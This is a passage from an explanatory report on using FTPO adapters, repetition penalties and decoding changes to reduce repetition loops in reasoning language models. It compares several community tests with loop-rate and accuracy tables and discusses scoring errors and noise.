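The adapters were only about five points, or seven problems, more accurate than the penalty, and the two set-ups also stored the cache differently. The evidence for using both is stronger. Adding the adapter to the penalty solved 16 problems that the penalty alone had missed, and missed 3 that the penalty alone had solved. A split this uneven would occur by chance about four times in a thousand. Adding the penalty to the adapter did not clearly change accuracy, but it removed many of the remaining loops. A user who can set a penalty should therefore try that first, and consider training if too many answers are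 still wrong.

### Why the cuts were smaller

jiguack also tested run9 with a limit of about 32,000 tokens and a larger cache:

| Set-up | Loop rate | Accuracy | Average tokens | Responses that hit the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 57.5% | 72.5% | 15,671 | not reported |
| run9 | 34.0% | 86.9% | 8,401 | 8.5% |
| run9 with penalty | 16.3% | 85.0% | 7,450 | 5.2% |

Accuracy rose by more than 14 points and average response length fell by almost half. But run9 cut the loop rate by only 41%, or 59% at the shorter limit, compared with an average of 91% in Jais 3.

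Long cycles of self-checking may be part of the reason. In 18 of the 153 responses from the untrained model, it reached the correct answer and then kept rechecking it until it ran out of tokens. One response went through a 228-word cycle 71 times, or about 16,000 words. A higher token limit leaves more room for such cycles, and many are probably too long for Antidoom's detector to find when it collects pairs.

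This explanation has limits, though. jiguack presents self-checking as a failure that the adapter removes, and trained run9 on examples of it. The card does not sort the remaining loops by kind, so they may have another cause.

The loop rate that jiguack reports includes responses that repeated themselves for a while and then finished. In the untrained run, the loop rate and the accuracy add up to 130%, so at least 30% of responses looped and were still marked correct. That is more than the 18 that got stuck after answering, so the others must have stopped repeating and finished. With run9, 34% of responses looped but only 8.5% reached the limit, so at least three-quarters of the looping responses ended before reaching it. A 34% loop rate on this test is therefore much less serious than it would be if every loop used up the budget.

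The adapter also seems to have caused some loops. With it, the model stopped looping on 46 problems and started looping on 10. New loops are a known risk of FTPO, although some of the 10 may be due to chance.

### Corrections and noise

The current figures date from 31 August 2026, when jiguack measured everything again. The earlier test used 100 problems, 70 of which had supplied training pairs. On that contaminated set, accuracy rose from 61% to 75%. In the clean test, it rose from 54.2% to 68.0%, so the contamination inflated both scores by about seven points but hardly affected the gain.

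jiguack also withdrew a warning that the training was useless or harmful with a cache of 4,096 tokens. The gain turned out to be the same, 11.1 points, at 3,072 and 4,096. Originally, jiguack had blamed the loops on cache compression as well. The untrained model looped at exactly the same rate with a full cache, which rules this out as the main cause.

Another error favoured the untrained model. For problems whose answer is a word, such as "east", the scoring program deleted the word and compared the response with an empty string. It also treated unfinished responses as empty, so on these problems it marked them correct, while it marked the adapters' correct answers wrong. Four of the 153 problems have such answers, so the error could shift a score by up to 2.6 points.

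Training also adds noise. Two runs with identical settings and the same random seed scored 66 and 72 on a 100-problem test, because GPU calculations are not perfectly repeatable. Two runs are too few to measure this variation well, but they suggest that a six-point difference could be noise. The gains of about 14 points are well above that, and the differences between the three adapters are well below it.

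This makes it hard to say how long to train. combined-v2 stopped after 35 steps and combined-v2b after 130. At the 8,000-token limit, the longer run looped less (19.6% versus 26.8%) with almost the same accuracy. At the higher limit, jiguack had results for only 30 problems, on which accuracy was 80.0% without training, 86.7% after 35 steps and 83.3% after 130. The two trained scores differ by a single problem, which is too little to confirm jiguack's suggestion that longer training may teach the model to finish before it has reasoned enough.

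All three adapters did well on mathematics, even though the two with published thresholds trained far past the chosen-win of 0.35 at which the Jais 3 team stopped. But jiguack reports tests only on mathematics, and the prompts were short, at 50 to 150 tokens, so the results don't show that the higher thresholds are safe.

Another way to rescue a looping response is what jiguack calls answer forcing. The software closes the reasoning trace and starts a sentence giving the final answer, and the model fills in only the value. On 49 AIME problems, this raised the untrained model's accuracy from 55.1% to 71.4%. It corrected 8 of the 22 responses that had failed to finish and made no correct answers wrong. The model still loops until it reaches its token limit, but a user who mainly wants correct answers could try this before training anything. jiguack had not yet tested it together with an adapter.

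### Three smaller tests

Two days after Liquid AI's post, Empero AI released *Qwythos 9B v2* (2026), a repaired version of a model based on Qwen3.5-9B. Empero AI trained on about 2,000 pairs and stopped at a chosen-win of 0.30. According to the model card, which the Hugging Face user nvcky reposted in *Qwythos*, the loop rate fell from 6.7% to 0% under greedy decoding and from 1.3% to 0.7% at temperature 0.6.

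The card does not give the number of responses, but all its loop rates match whole numbers of loops in 150 responses. If that was the sample size, the model looped 10 times before training and never afterwards, though its true loop rate after training could still be 2%. At temperature 0.6, loops would have fallen from two to one.

Empero AI describes the model's abilities as preserved, but the benchmark scores are mixed:

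| Benchmark | Before FTPO | After FTPO |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 95.0% | 96.4% |
| GSM8K | 92.2% | 93.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 52.0% | 49.0% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 79.9% | 77.4% |

The two drops amount to six problems out of 198 and four out of 164, so chance could explain them. The method may also have made the model slightly worse. Because the original model rarely looped, preventing loops rescued few answers that could offset such a loss.

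The same card gives a loop rate of 2.7% under greedy decoding for Qwen3.5-9B before Empero AI trained it, so this is another case in which fine-tuning made a model loop more. jiguack measured 48.4% for a model with the same name, using different prompts and possibly a different version, which shows that a loop rate is hard to interpret without knowing how it was tested.

Dasilva trained Qwen3-14B with only 58 pairs and cut loops from 21 to 8. Part of that difference could come from compression, because the untrained model was Alibaba's official compressed version, while Dasilva compressed the trained one with a different method. The probability of so large a gap by chance is about 2%, but that calculation can't separate the effect of training from the effect of compression.

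Dasilva also found indirect evidence that the training changed little else. To speed up generation, a small draft model can predict the next few tokens, and the main model keeps those consistent with its own predictions. Using a draft model made for the original Qwen3-14B, the official version accepted 25.5% of the predicted tokens and the trained version accepted 30.8%. If FTPO had greatly altered ordinary text, the acceptance rate should have dropped.

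Quazim0t0 reported the most negative results. FTPO removed most of the loops in Quazim0t0's 86-million-parameter models, but the models also lost much of their ability to reuse context. Changing only the decoding worked better. When Quazim0t0 scored possible continuations by their probability, with deductions for repeated four-token sequences, the loop rate of the model without FTPO training fell from 64% to 0% in 90 responses.

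Quazim0t0 now relies on the decoder to handle most loops and uses FTPO for a different fault, in which the model keeps answering the previous question after the user changes the subject. The rejected token is the one that starts the outdated reply. Before training, the model got stuck on the old subject in three of six test conversations with greedy decoding and in two with the improved decoding. After training, it got stuck in none, and perplexity rose by only 0.2%. Six conversations are very few, and results from models this small may not apply to larger ones.
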